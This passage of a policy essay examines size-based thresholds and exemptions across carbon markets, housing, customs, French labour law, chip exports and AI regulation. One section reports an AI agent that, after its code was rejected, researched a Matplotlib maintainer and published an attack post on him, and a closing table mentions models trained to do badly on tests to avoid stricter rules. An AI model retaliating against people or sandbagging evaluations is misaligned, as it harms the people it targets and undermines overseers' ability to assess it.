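Oumarou's *Threshold-based-exemption in environmental regulation and firms dynamics*, an earlier account of the same research, calls a charge on only the excess a "partial exemption". The 2024 paper gives no figures for this design but reports that it would raise both output and emissions compared with the present rules. That makes sense, because plants that had stopped at 25,000 tonnes could expand and pay only for the extra. By contrast, ending the exemption at an unchanged carbon price would cut emissions by 0.23%. Charging only the excess would remove the reason to stay small but lose some of the emission cuts that came from staying small. It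 would also give every large plant its first 25,000 tonnes free.

The study supports the exemption more strongly than Oumarou acknowledges. Ending the exemption would require permits for about two-thirds more plants but cover only about 1% more emissions. The 0.05% gain in output is small for that many new permits, and the model omits the government's cost of supervising the extra plants. The result depends on how concentrated California's emissions are. Where small parties cause a fifth of the harm, the same exemption would be much harder to defend.

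### England's plan for three sizes of site

England's planning rules have a single main line for housing, at ten homes. UK Government's *Reforming Site Thresholds*, a working paper from May 2025, argued that this was too crude, since the system treated an application for 10 homes much like one for 1,000. The share of planning permissions on sites of one to nine homes had fallen from 21% in 2010–11 to 9.3% in 2023–24. The paper proposed a new medium category, with duties that would increase with the size of the site:

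| | Under 10 homes, up to 0.5 hectares | 10 to 49 homes, up to 1 hectare | 50 or more homes, or a larger site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving more wildlife habitat than before | Simpler rules or a full exemption | Simpler calculation | Full rules |
| Affordable homes | Usually none | Expected, with quicker negotiations | Expected |
| Levy for building safety | Exempt | Possibly exempt | Payable |
| Reports on the speed of building | Exempt | Exempt | Required |
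| Time limit for a decision | 8 weeks | 13 weeks | 13 weeks |

The plan would make the step at ten homes smaller and create a new one at 50. The limit on area matters as much as the number of homes. With a one-hectare limit, a builder with a two-hectare field would be in the top category however few homes they proposed, so they would gain nothing by leaving some out.

Local Government Lawyer's *Government launches consultation on latest revisions to National Planning Policy Framework* reported that in December 2025 ministers decided to go further than the working paper and let larger sites count as medium. The planning consultancy Lichfields put the draft policy's limit at 2.5 hectares. The same builder could now put 49 homes on a field with room for 70 and qualify for the lighter duties. This would work against the government's aim of denser building, although the builder would gain only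 modestly by dropping to 49, since medium sites would still have to provide affordable homes. The government also decided to exempt sites of up to 0.2 hectares from the wildlife rule, an exemption that required a change in the law.

The consultation closed on 10 March 2026 and the government published its response on 17 August, according to the housing ministry's consultation page, *National Planning Policy Framework* (MHCLG, 2025).

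### Liability at any size

Ordinary civil liability already covers small parties. In most legal systems, people who carelessly injure somebody have to pay for the damage, whether they run a multinational or a club website. They don't have to file anything in advance, and because liability has no size threshold, they have no reason to stay small to avoid it. If the volunteer's bot for teenage boxers tells a 15-year-old to stop drinking water before a weigh-in, the family could sue.

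The weakness of relying on liability, as Kaplow noted, is that small parties often can't pay damages. Suppose a service has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing £1 million of harm, so the expected harm is £1,000. If its operator has only £20,000, its expected liability is at most £20, and it has no financial reason to spend £200 on a precaution that would remove the danger. Kaplow cites a 1990 study by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, who found a large increase in the number of small companies in hazardous industries where firms faced liability. He points out that inability to pay damages is a standard reason for regulating an activity in advance, yet exemptions often cover the firms least able to pay.

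The Saco Tannery Corporation in Maine, for example, contaminated 212 acres with chromium sludge, acid and other waste, then went out of business. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Olympia Snowe, Deregulation, and Her 'Small' Business Cover* notes that the company would probably have counted as a small business, since federal rules set the limit for tanneries at 500 workers.

Liability with no minimum threshold also creates pressure to add one. Under the American Superfund law, firms of any size can have to pay to clean up a toxic waste site they contributed to. Dixon (2000), in *Releasing Small Firms from Superfund Liability*, found that most of the liable businesses were small. Congress had considered several proposals to exempt them, which would have cut legal costs and sped up cleanups, and Dixon judged that releasing them would cost little relative to the number of firms involved.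 In 2002 Congress exempted firms that had sent only tiny amounts of waste.

### The price of a short notice

Even a one-page form has a fixed cost. If filing a notice takes £20 of somebody's time and avoids a penny of harm per user, it is worthwhile only for services with more than 2,000 users, and the football club's chatbot has 200. Bradford points out that any bottom tier has a size below which a complete exemption is better.

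Fixed costs can also be larger than they look. In California's carbon market, firms can meet part of their obligation with offsets, which are credits for cutting emissions elsewhere. Offsets have sometimes cost less than two-thirds as much as a permit, yet many firms never bought one. *Transaction Costs of Emissions Offsets* (Robinson, 2026) attributes this to fixed transaction costs, using data from 2013 to 2020. These firms are large enough to need permits. But the costs include the perceived risk of buying offsets, so the study is weaker evidence about simple paperwork.

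If everyone has to file a notice, nobody has to find out whether they qualify for an exemption, which is one of the burdens Bradford counts against exemptions. A universal £20 notice may therefore be less of a burden on a volunteer than an exemption with an unclear boundary.

The other worry is that notices would swamp the regulator. If a million operators filed one and an official spent five minutes on each, the work would take about fifty people a year. But unlike a permit application, a notice doesn't require a decision, so the regulator can leave notices in a searchable register until it needs them. If the company behind the football club's chatbot discovered that its model was revealing home addresses, the regulator could use the register to find which clubs to warn.

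After a court struck down the EPA's exemption for farm fumes, *When the Exemption Becomes the Rule* (Stender, 2018) suggested that an agency that wants to protect small businesses can instead keep the duty to report and choose not to prosecute small businesses that break it. This keeps the law simple and lets the agency act against a small operator that does serious harm. But a small farmer who doesn't report is still breaking the law, and has to trust that future officials will be as lenient.

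## Whether small uses do small harm, alone and together

All four approaches spare or favour some parties on the assumption that they do little harm. That assumption can fail because a huge number of tiny harms add up, as American customs officials came to believe about cheap parcels, or because a handful of small users do great harm while nearly everyone else does none. Tiny harms that add up need a rule for everybody, but if a few users do most of the damage, a rule only has to reach those few.

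### The parcel exemption

In 1938 the US Congress let customs officials waive the duty on goods worth $1 or less, because collecting it cost more than it brought in. Congress raised the limit to $5 in 1978, $200 in 1993 and $800 in 2016, for goods that one person imports on one day, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption* (2026). The 1978 increase roughly matched inflation, but the later ones far exceeded it, since $1 in 1938 is worth about $23 today. The statute's purpose stayed the same, but at a 10% tariff the duty on an $800 parcel is $80, which is not a trivial amount.

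Customs handled 139 million exempt parcels in 2015 and 1.36 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, or about 3.7 million a day. The agency attributes the rise to online shopping, the higher limit and a quick electronic form it introduced in 2019, and says the pandemic sped it up. *De Minimis Suspension Remains in Place*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, cites a White House statement that most of the parcels came from China and Hong Kong.

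American shoppers gained from the exemption, especially poorer ones. In *The Value of De Minimis Imports*, Pablo Fajgelbaum and Amit Khandelwal (2024) used shipment records from three global carriers and the customs agency to show that people in poorer postcodes were more likely to import exempt parcels, particularly from China. They estimated that ending the exemption would reduce overall welfare by $10.9 billion to $13 billion and would hurt poorer and minority households most. Some foreign sellers gained too. A congressional committee on China estimated in 2023 that two online retailers, Shein and Temu, probably sent more than 30% of the parcels. Shops that imported the same goods by the container had to pay duty on them.

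A large total is not by itself a reason to end an exemption. If it costs $6 to collect $4 of duty, collecting it wastes $2 on one parcel and $2.7 billion on 1.36 billion parcels. The case depends on what has changed for each parcel. Customs argues that collection has become cheap, because importers now file electronically and computers check the entries, and that recent tariffs have raised the duty owed. If collection cost 50 cents and the duty came to $10, each parcel would bring in $9.50 net. The agency's argument is plausible, but its assessment compared the rule with a suspension already in force, so it found no new costs or benefits and did not weigh shoppers' losses against the revenue.

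The number of parcels matters more for safety. Officers had to decide whether to release many of them based on a cargo list that often didn't properly identify the sender, recipient or contents. Customs believes that smugglers of fentanyl, guns and counterfeit goods used low-value parcels because they expected to go unnoticed among so many others. An extra parcel of socks does no harm on its own, but it leaves officers with slightly less attention for the rest.

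Customs tried milder remedies before it gave up on the exemption. The 2019 form collected more data, but many importers who used it undervalued or misclassified their goods. In January 2025 the agency proposed to require more data on all exempt parcels and to exclude goods subject to certain special tariffs. It later dropped both ideas because more data would not bring in any duty and it expected importers to find ways around a partial exclusion.

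President Trump used an economic emergency law to suspend the de minimis tariff exemption for China and Hong Kong on 2 May 2025 and for all other countries on 29 August (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that this law does not let a president impose tariffs. The ruling did not address the suspension, and Trump renewed it the same day. In June, Customs added a suspension under its own powers. On 13 August the Court of International Trade upheld the President's suspension, according to TaxProf Blog's *CIT Upholds Trump’s Suspension of the De Minimis Tariff Exemption* (2026). Congress has repealed the exemption from 1 July 2027. Genuine gifts worth up to $100 and travellers' goods worth up to $200 can still enter duty-free.

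The European Union has moved in the same direction. In 2021 it ended a VAT exemption for imports worth up to €22, but it kept a customs exemption for parcels worth up to €150. About 4.6 billion low-value parcels arrived in 2024, more than 90% of them from China. In November 2025 finance ministers agreed to abolish the customs exemption once a new EU data system was ready, which they expected in 2028. A month later they agreed on a stopgap, a flat duty of €3 on each type of item in these parcels from 1 July 2026. A flat duty saves officials from working out the right tariff for each item, but it is crude, because it equals 60% of the value of a €5 item and 2% of a €150 one.

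### When a few small users do most of the harm

The fentanyl parcels raise a different problem from the uncollected duty. Suppose a law exempts a million small AI deployments, each expected to cause 10p of harm a year, and a £2 yearly check on each would remove that harm. Checking them all would cost £2 million a year to prevent £100,000 of harm, so the exemption makes sense.

Suppose that 100 of the million deployments have an expected harm of £50,000 each. Perhaps some clone people's voices to defraud their relatives, and others advise patients on doses of strong painkillers. These 100 add £5 million of expected harm, which raises the average across the million from 10p to about £5.10. The £2 check now pays for itself, although the other 999,900 deployments are as harmless as before.

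An exemption that excludes certain uses can do better still. Suppose the law lists a few risky uses, and that 5,000 of the deployments fall under them, including all of the dangerous 100:

| Policy | Cost of checks | Harm avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt all one million | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Check all one million | £2 million | £5.1 million | £3.1 million |
| Check only the 5,000 in listed uses | £10,000 | £5 million | £4.99 million |

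The list does not have to be perfect. It would still be better than checking everybody if it included only 63 of the 100.

Checking everybody also has to remove at least 39% of the harm to be worth the money, and £2 buys a few minutes of an official's time. A fraudster who clones voices won't admit it on a form. A list of uses has the same weakness against liars, but it wastes much less money on honest people and prevents an offender from claiming the exemption after being caught.

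Rare severe harms are easy to miss in a survey. If a regulator examined 1,000 of the million deployments at random, it would have a 90% chance of finding none of the dangerous 100. If it found none, it would estimate the average harm at 10p. Even if it examined 10,000, it would have a 37% chance of finding none. Bad data can hide the same kind of risk, as when the drone task force left collisions with aircraft out of its calculation.

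### What small AI users do

Most small deployments are probably as mundane as the football club's chatbot. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that only 5% to 15% of AI systems would count as high-risk. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by economists at OpenAI and several universities, used software to sort about a million conversations by topic. Nearly 80% were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing. Neither source measures harm, because the Commission was estimating how many systems its own categories would cover, and a request for practical guidance can be for help with a crime. Both are good evidence that a typical use does little harm, but they can't rule out 100 dangerous deployments in a million.

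The clearest evidence of severe harm from small users concerns fake sexual images. For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt searched two public libraries of AI models, Civitai and Hugging Face, for image models adapted to depict a particular real person. They found nearly 35,000, which people had downloaded almost 15 million times since late 2022. About 96% depicted identifiable women, from celebrities to people with small social media followings. Making such a model can take as little as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a home computer, because the maker only trains a small add-on to a large existing model.

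The researchers counted models and downloads, so the study can't show how many sexual images people made. But many of the models had tags such as "porn" or "nude", so some users almost certainly wanted to make sexual images.

Every size threshold discussed so far would exempt these models. Most of their makers have no staff and little revenue. Fifteen minutes of computing on a top gaming card uses about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, a millionth of the lowest compute threshold in use. The average model had about 430 downloads, so an exemption for services with fewer than 1,000 users would probably cover most of them. One model can still ruin the life of the woman it depicts, even if only 430 people have it.

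Websites that do the same work for a fee are larger, but still small by the standards of AI law. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, looked at 85 "nudify" sites in 2025. Together they had about 18.5 million visitors a month, and Indicator estimated that such sites might earn up to $36 million a year. Even a single site that earned all of this would fall far below California's $500 million revenue threshold.

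Small users can also run more capable models at home than they could a year or two ago. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on one top-end gaming card, which cost about $2,500, scored as well on standard tests as the leading models had 6 to 12 months earlier. If that gap has held, a home computer with such a card can now do roughly what the best models did between December 2025 and June 2026. The real gap is probably longer, because developers may tune small models to do well on these tests.

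This makes compute thresholds less reassuring about hobbyists, who can download a model that a large company trained. An ability that seems safe because only a few companies can afford it may be available to hobbyists within a year or so. However, the Epoch comparison measures ability rather than harm, and most people who run a better model at home will use it for the same harmless things as before.

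Privately run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, have also hurt people other than their users. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the free charting software Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent because the project wanted a human to be responsible for contributions. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that people can install on their own computers. The agent looked up information about Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh described the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and said they had given it little supervision.

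This is a single case, and an angry blog post is a modest harm to a programmer who can answer it publicly. But the case shows that one person with one agent can harm a stranger who may not know whom to complain to. It also involves harm that adds up, because Shambaugh's project had been receiving more and more poor contributions from people using AI, and each one took up some of a volunteer's time. One bad contribution does little damage, so a test of each sender's harm would exempt them all, just as assessing small projects separately can miss the cumulative effects that concern environmental law. A project can require a human to take responsibility for each contribution, as Matplotlib did, without knowing how large the sender is.

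### The EU's ban on sexual deepfake tools

In 2026 the EU dealt with one rare and severe harm by banning the use that caused it. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the ban followed a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok. Users had asked Grok to undress people in photographs, so the harm came from a large company as well as small websites.

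The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which also kept registration for systems that use the AI Act's filter, prohibits AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons that do not show a realistic body or pictures that do not show an identifiable person.

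A provider breaks the ban by offering a system that is meant to make such material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly make it without much technical modification and lacks reasonable safeguards. These safeguards can include filtering the training data, refusing certain requests and checking the output. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so someone who gets such an image by accident does not break it.

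The ban has no threshold for staff, revenue, users or computing power. *Chapter II*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of part of the Act, defines providers to include individuals and those who offer a system free of charge. The Act's general exclusion for open-source systems does not apply to prohibited practices. Lawmakers considered open-source releases when they wrote the ban, and wanted the duty to correct misuse to take account of how a provider distributes its system. For example, a provider who has published a model for download can stop hosting it but can't switch off the copies people already have.

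The maximum fine depends on a company's size. For large companies, it is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the Act's general rule on fines, small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two amounts, so a company with an annual turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €70,000.

The ban has weaker coverage of private individuals, for three reasons:

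- The AI Act does not impose duties on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and the 2026 law left that exclusion in place. A teenager who undresses a classmate's photograph at home is probably outside the ban.
- The ban covers AI systems, while the Act's preamble describes a model as only a component of a system. It is uncertain whether somebody who posts one of the add-on files that Hawkins and his colleagues counted has offered a system.
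- Placing a system on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free. A hobbyist could argue that sharing a file with strangers is not commercial, although the ban also covers putting a system into service.

Other laws may cover some of these cases. A 2024 EU directive requires member states, by June 2027, to criminalize creating such an image and making it public where this is likely to cause serious harm. But a person who makes the image and keeps it without sharing it may fall outside both laws. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines about the ban until 8 January 2027, so it could still settle the doubt about add-on files.

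The ban therefore applies at any size to those who offer the tools as a business, but not clearly to everyone who makes or shares them. Excluding dangerous uses from an exemption in this way places little burden on nearly everyone else. The football club's chatbot only produces text, so the volunteer has nothing to file or change. The burden falls on people who offer image generators, including very small ones, because they need safeguards even if they never intended their tool to make sexual images. Meeting that requirement is harder for a hobbyist than for a company with its own safety team. The ban requires "reasonable and adequate" measures, which may leave authorities some room to expect less of a simple system.

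Finding offenders is the larger problem. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), citing an analysis by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online that afternoon. The tenth, which operated under Estonian law, seemed to have gone. Together the ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. The analysis was commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament, who want tougher enforcement. A count on the first day is weak evidence of how the ban will work in a year, but it does show that the owners of those nine sites did not shut them down merely because they had become illegal.

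Authorities may do better by putting pressure on the few large companies that bring small providers their customers. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, the Commission asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta on the ban's first day what they do to keep such apps from spreading. It used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Similarly, Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 after pressure from payment companies. Neither step requires officials to find each maker, but people keep any models they have already downloaded.

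## How regulated parties shrink or split to stay under a threshold

A threshold gives people above it a reason to get below it. Some do less of the activity, which is fairly harmless because the activity really is smaller afterwards. Others split the activity into parts, report a false figure, or redesign a product so that it measures less, and these responses can leave the harm unchanged. Providers can't escape the EU's ban on sexual deepfake tools by staying small, because it applies to providers of any size.

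### What a firm gains by shrinking or splitting

Take again the rule that costs each firm £2,000 and exempts those up to the break-even size of 500 units, and suppose that each unit brings in £10 of profit. A firm that would otherwise make 600 units earns £6,000 before it pays for the rule and £4,000 afterwards. If it stops at 500 units it earns £5,000, so it shrinks. A firm of 700 units earns £5,000 either way, and anything larger does better to comply. With a limit of *L* units, a compliance cost of *C* and a profit of *p* per unit, a firm of *q* units gains by shrinking if:

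*q* < *L* + *C* / *p*

Suppose a rule exempts firms that sell up to 500 units, complying costs £2,000, and each unit earns £10 of profit. A firm has to sell more than 700 units (500 + 2,000 / 10) to earn more than it would by stopping at 500. We would therefore expect unusually many firms at 500 units and hardly any between 501 and 700. The range narrows as profit per unit rises. At £40 per unit, only firms that would otherwise sell between 501 and 549 units would shrink.

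A firm of 1,600 units would have to give up £11,000 of profit to get down to 500, so it won't shrink. But it could divide itself into four firms of 400 units, all of them exempt. That takes three extra legal entities. If each costs £400 a year to run, the firm spends £1,200 to avoid £2,000. If each costs £700, it would spend £2,100, and it complies instead. The firm's yearly profit under each choice would be:

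| Output without the rule | Comply | Shrink to 500 units | Split, at £400 per extra entity | Split, at £700 per extra entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 units | £4,000 | £5,000 | £5,600 | £5,300 |
| 1,600 units | £14,000 | £5,000 | £14,800 | £13,900 |
| 4,000 units | £38,000 | £5,000 | £37,200 | £35,100 |

Where splitting is cheap, even the 600-unit firm prefers it to shrinking. If each extra entity costs £400, splitting saves money for firms of up to 2,500 units, and at £700 for firms of up to 1,500. If an extra entity cost only £20, as opening another online account might, a firm of 50,000 units could save money by splitting into a hundred. American importers also had a cheap way to split when they could send goods in separate parcels worth less than $800 each.

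Splitting can do much more damage than shrinking. Suppose, as before, that a unit does £5 of harm without the rule and £1 with it. When the 600-unit firm shrinks, the harm it does rises by £1,900 and its profit by £1,000, a net loss to society of £900. This loss is limited because a firm that shrinks can do at most 500 units' worth of harm. When the 1,600-unit firm splits, the harm it does rises from £1,600 to £8,000 and it saves only £800, a net loss of £5,600. The cheaper it is to split, the larger the firms that can do so, and the greater the exempt harm.

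### Buildings of exactly 99 flats

New York City offers an unusually clear case because the flats in a building are easy to count. In April 2024 a state property tax break called 485-x took effect for new rental buildings that include some affordable flats. In much of the city, developers who claim it for a building with 100 flats or more must pay construction workers at least $40 an hour. In some areas the minimum is $72 for projects with more than 150 flats.

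The count of new buildings comes from *Q3 2025 Construction Pipeline Report Shows Spike in Proposed Multiple Dwelling Units* (2025) by the Real Estate Board of New York (REBNY), the developers' trade body. It is based on the applications that developers file with the city. Developers proposed 13 buildings with exactly 99 flats from 2008 to 2023, and 21 in the third quarter of 2025 alone. Of the 207 residential buildings they proposed in that quarter, 61 had between 50 and 99 flats and only two had between 100 and 149.

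REBNY has a motive to stress these figures because its members want the wage rules changed. But a general building boom can't explain them. The number of flats proposed that quarter was 2.6 times the average since 2008, while the number of 99-flat buildings was about a hundred times the earlier rate. The building unions don't dispute the pattern. Gary LaBarbera, who leads an alliance of them, accused the developers of circumventing the law. By April 2026 the total since the tax break began had reached at least 154, according to Commercial Observer's *The Developers Trying to Make New York’s 485-x Multifamily Incentive Work*.

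Developers shrank the plans for some of these buildings. The Real Deal's *The era of 99-unit buildings has arrived* reports that Joseph Safdie cut his plan to 99 flats on a Brooklyn site he owns that would normally hold about 140. Another developer, Andrea Gjini, told Commercial Observer that he had cut a plan from 120 flats to 99.

Other developers split a project into several buildings. One company spread 450 flats in Downtown Brooklyn over five buildings, and another filed plans for three 99-flat buildings on a single site nearby. A developer in Queens was working on six. *Westbridge Realty Files Plans for Three 99-Unit Buildings in the Bronx* (Durso, 2026) reported plans for three more in August 2026. A broker who sold land in the Bronx for two such buildings called them "a work-around for the prevailing wage".

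The calculation is similar to that of the 1,600-unit firm. Suppose a site has room for 297 flats that would cost $400,000 each to build, or about $119 million in all. The Real Deal cites estimates that construction costs above the threshold have risen by 15% to 25%. Even at 15%, the wage rules would add about $18 million. Three buildings of 99 flats are therefore cheaper if each of the two extra buildings adds less than $9 million for lifts, stairs, roofs and boilers. Bob Knakal, a broker who sells large sites, said developers who did this calculation were finding it better to split.

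Developers may be more worried about penalties than about higher wages. *The Daily Dirt*, from The Real Deal, reports that the minimum wage for buildings of 100 to 149 flats is close to what developers already pay on smaller ones, but that they and their lenders fear severe penalties if they fall short of it by mistake. In the £2,000 example, *C* would then have to include the expected cost of an honest mistake. This could explain why hardly anyone builds above the threshold, even though the developer Sergey Rybak says the tax break makes no drastic difference to costs.

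Shrinking does more damage here than under a pollution rule, where a factory that shrinks at least emits less. A developer who cuts 41 flats from a plan adds fewer homes to a city that is short of them, and construction workers get less work and no guaranteed wage. If the developer splits the project instead, all the flats still get built, and the only losses are the guaranteed wage and the cost of duplicate lobbies and lifts. Counting 99-flat buildings doesn't show which happened, because a 140-flat plan cut to 99 is counted the same way as one of three 99-flat buildings on a site for 297.

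The largest projects may be starting to comply, as the calculation predicts. In the last quarter of 2025, REBNY counted six proposed buildings with at least 150 flats in the areas with the highest wages. *The developer bucking New York’s 99-unit trend* (Burke, 2026) reported in June that TF Cornerstone planned to claim the tax break for three large projects in Brooklyn. That would make it the first developer to come under the wage rules, more than two years after they took effect. In late 2025 the company had applied to build 792 flats in Brooklyn, which it would have had to split among eight buildings to keep each under 100.

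### Factories below the pollution limits

The Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, puts much heavier duties on a factory classed as a "major source". The threshold is usually 100 tons of a pollutant a year, but 25 tons in some places with very bad air and 10 tons in the air district around Los Angeles. Major sources must meet tighter standards and renew their permits more often. Where the air is already poor, they must also buy offsets for the pollution they add.

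Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025), in *Size-Based Environmental Regulation*, collected permits from the 1990s to the 2020s for 46,348 facilities in nine states, nearly half of them in Illinois. They found bunching below all three limits. Their index of inspections, penalties and other official actions was half a standard deviation higher for major sources, so crossing the line brings more scrutiny as well as stricter standards. In the model they fitted to the data, crossing the 100-ton line was worthwhile only for factories of about 124 tons or more. That gap corresponds to the one between 500 and 700 units in the example. When they presented this work in September 2025, they had not yet released their estimates of what other policies would achieve.

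Ozaltun and colleagues interpret the bunching as large firms shrinking to avoid regulation, but some of the shrinking may be only on paper. The law uses a factory's "potential to emit" rather than its actual emissions. That figure is an engineering estimate of the most the factory could release in a year, given its design, its control equipment and any limit on its operating hours. Ozaltun and colleagues describe it as hard, but not impossible, to manipulate. Factories near the threshold actually emit only about a fifth of their potential.

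A factory that runs for 4,000 hours a year and emits 60 tons has the potential to emit about 131 tons if it could run for all 8,760 hours, which makes it a major source. Its owner can accept a permit that caps operation at 6,000 hours, lowering its potential emissions to 90 tons and putting it below the threshold. The factory still emits 60 tons, but the cap stops the owner from running it round the clock later.

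The bunching may look stronger here than in California's carbon market because an owner can change a permit more easily than a production line. California's threshold depends on reported emissions, and Oumarou found only patchy signs of bunching there.

### French firms with 49 employees

In France, many duties begin when a firm reaches 50 employees. It must set up a works council, a body of staff representatives with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, along with a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. Economists have long treated the spike in the number of firms with 49 employees as a standard example of firms shrinking to stay under a threshold.

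The best-known study, *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016), uses the tax returns of about 200,000 French manufacturing firms a year. In most countries, the number of firms falls along a smooth curve as size increases. In France, there are too many firms just below 50 employees and too few just above, and at every larger size there are fewer firms than the curve for small firms would predict. About 12% of firms with 49 employees had exactly 49 again the following year, while only 4% of firms with 47 stayed at 47.

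From these gaps they estimated that the rules act like a 2.3% tax on labour, and that crossing the threshold isn't worthwhile for a firm that would end up with fewer than 59 employees. They estimated the total loss at 3.4% of GDP. It would be 1.3% if wages were fully flexible, but French wages don't fall far enough to absorb the cost, so some people lose their jobs.

A group that wanted 50 employees could run two firms of 25, but it would have to keep separate accounts and show that each firm really operated independently. Splitting can't explain the whole pattern, because the break at 50 employees also appeared among firms that belonged to no group. But counting each group's firms together made the break less pronounced, which suggests that some groups had split.

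In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) found strong evidence that many firms lied about their size. Others had doubted this because France employed 2,190 inspectors and threatened offenders with prison. Employers report their own headcount on tax returns. When Askenazy and colleagues recalculated it from each employee's payroll records, using the same definition, the spike in firms with 49 employees disappeared. The share of firms under-reporting their staff jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees tended to leave out one and firms with 51 tended to leave out two, so that both declared 49.

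Firms that under-declare their headcount run little risk. Mistakes in payroll records bring heavy fines, but the headcount on a tax return doesn't affect the tax, so inspectors have little reason to check it. It is also often the only public figure, so a union looking for firms without a works council has to rely on it. About 25% of firms that declared just under 50 staff had a works council, against about 60% of those that declared more. When Askenazy and colleagues sorted the same firms by their true size, there was practically no jump at 50, so the duties followed the declared headcount.

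Garicano and colleagues could reply that payroll data gave them similar cost estimates, because the estimates depend mainly on the shortage of firms at all sizes above 50 and much less on the spike. Some of the effect may therefore be real. But their estimate of the cost to the economy assumes that firms above the threshold obey the rules, and about 40% of the firms that declared more than 49 staff had no works council. They also took a rise in investment per worker just below the threshold as a sign that firms were buying machines instead of hiring, but underreporting staff could produce the same rise. If a firm with 52 employees declares 49, its investment per worker looks 6% higher even though it has changed nothing.

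Most of these firms neither shrank nor split. Askenazy and colleagues found that firms that under-reported grew about as fast as those that did not. This matters for any threshold based on a figure the regulated party supplies, including training compute, unless an official can compare the figure with a record that is riskier to falsify.

A payroll tax gives better evidence of real shrinking. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, studied what happened after a government abolished a tax increase that applied above a certain firm size. They estimate that the tax increase had reduced the number of firms above the threshold by 18%, and employment, capital and output by 10% at the firms it affected. A standard comparison of affected and unaffected firms, before and after the change, would have shown almost no effect. They say this is because the threshold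 is a barrier to growth, so it affects firms far from it. A firm that stops at the threshold this year also doesn't become a much larger firm ten years later, and counting firms near the threshold would miss that loss.

### Lighter drones and slower chips

A manufacturer can design its product to stay under a threshold, so that every customer does too. In 2019, the drone maker DJI launched a 249-gram camera drone, one gram under the American and European registration limits. For Japan, where the limit was then 200 grams, it sold a 199-gram version with a smaller battery, which cut the flight time from 30 minutes to 18.

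Making a drone lighter to stay under a weight threshold is mostly real shrinking. Buyers in Japan got less flying time in exchange for the lower weight, and a lighter drone does less damage when it falls. By the task force's formula, a 249-gram drone hits with about a third of the energy of a 430-gram drone of the same shape, the weight of an earlier DJI model. The redesign reduced that danger but did not protect the neighbours' privacy.

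When a limit measures the wrong thing, a company can redesign its product to stay under it, as Nvidia did with US limits on AI chip exports. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. It later made the H800, a similar version of its newer H100.

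These chips complied with the rule, but the activity that worried the government hardly shrank. Slower data exchange makes training a large model on many chips less efficient, but engineers can work around much of that loss. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

The Commerce Department tightened the rule in October 2023. It dropped the test of data exchange, so computing speed alone brought the A800 and H800 under the restrictions. It also added a test of computing speed per square millimetre of chip, to stop manufacturers from avoiding the restrictions by splitting the same total computing power across a larger number of smaller chips.

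Nvidia then designed the H20. It scored 2,368 on the government's measure of total performance, just below one of the new limits of 2,400, while the H100 scores about 15,800. This time the computing speed fell, by 85%. But the H20 has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster, which helps with running trained models. The new limit therefore restrained training much more than everyday use, the same gap that Ansari found in compute thresholds for models. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20 too.

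### Ways around the EU's AI Act

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how companies might avoid the AI Act while obeying its wording. Estimates of the cost of compliance run as high as €400,000 for some systems, so companies have good reason to look for a lawful way out. They also have good reason not to lie, because the fines for breaking the Act can be far higher.

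They sort the methods by what the company tries to escape, which can be the whole Act, the duties from which an exemption frees it, or a category with stricter duties. They published in June 2025, before most of the Act's duties applied, and acknowledged that little avoidance had yet come to light. Much of their support comes from other laws and from practices that companies may follow for other reasons:

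| What the company escapes | Type of avoidance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The whole Act | Placing a person or simple software between the model and the result, then arguing that the system is not AI | Conjecture, with a parallel in American rules on medical devices |
| The whole Act | Keeping the servers or the people who use the output outside the EU | Conjecture under the Act; Google made a similar argument about servers in an Illinois privacy case |
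| Duties covered by an exemption | Describing commercial work as research | Conjecture, although research datasets have ended up in commercial products |
| Duties covered by an exemption | Calling a model open source while restricting its use or withholding key details | Observed, but the motive is unproven |
| A stricter category | Presenting a product as general-purpose when people use it for a high-risk purpose | Possibly observed in education |
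| A stricter category | Choosing tests on which a model does badly, or training it to do badly on them | Researchers have trained models to do this, but nobody has shown a company doing it to avoid the Act |
| A stricter category | Keeping training compute below the threshold | Small models trained on the output of large ones are common, but the motive is conjecture |
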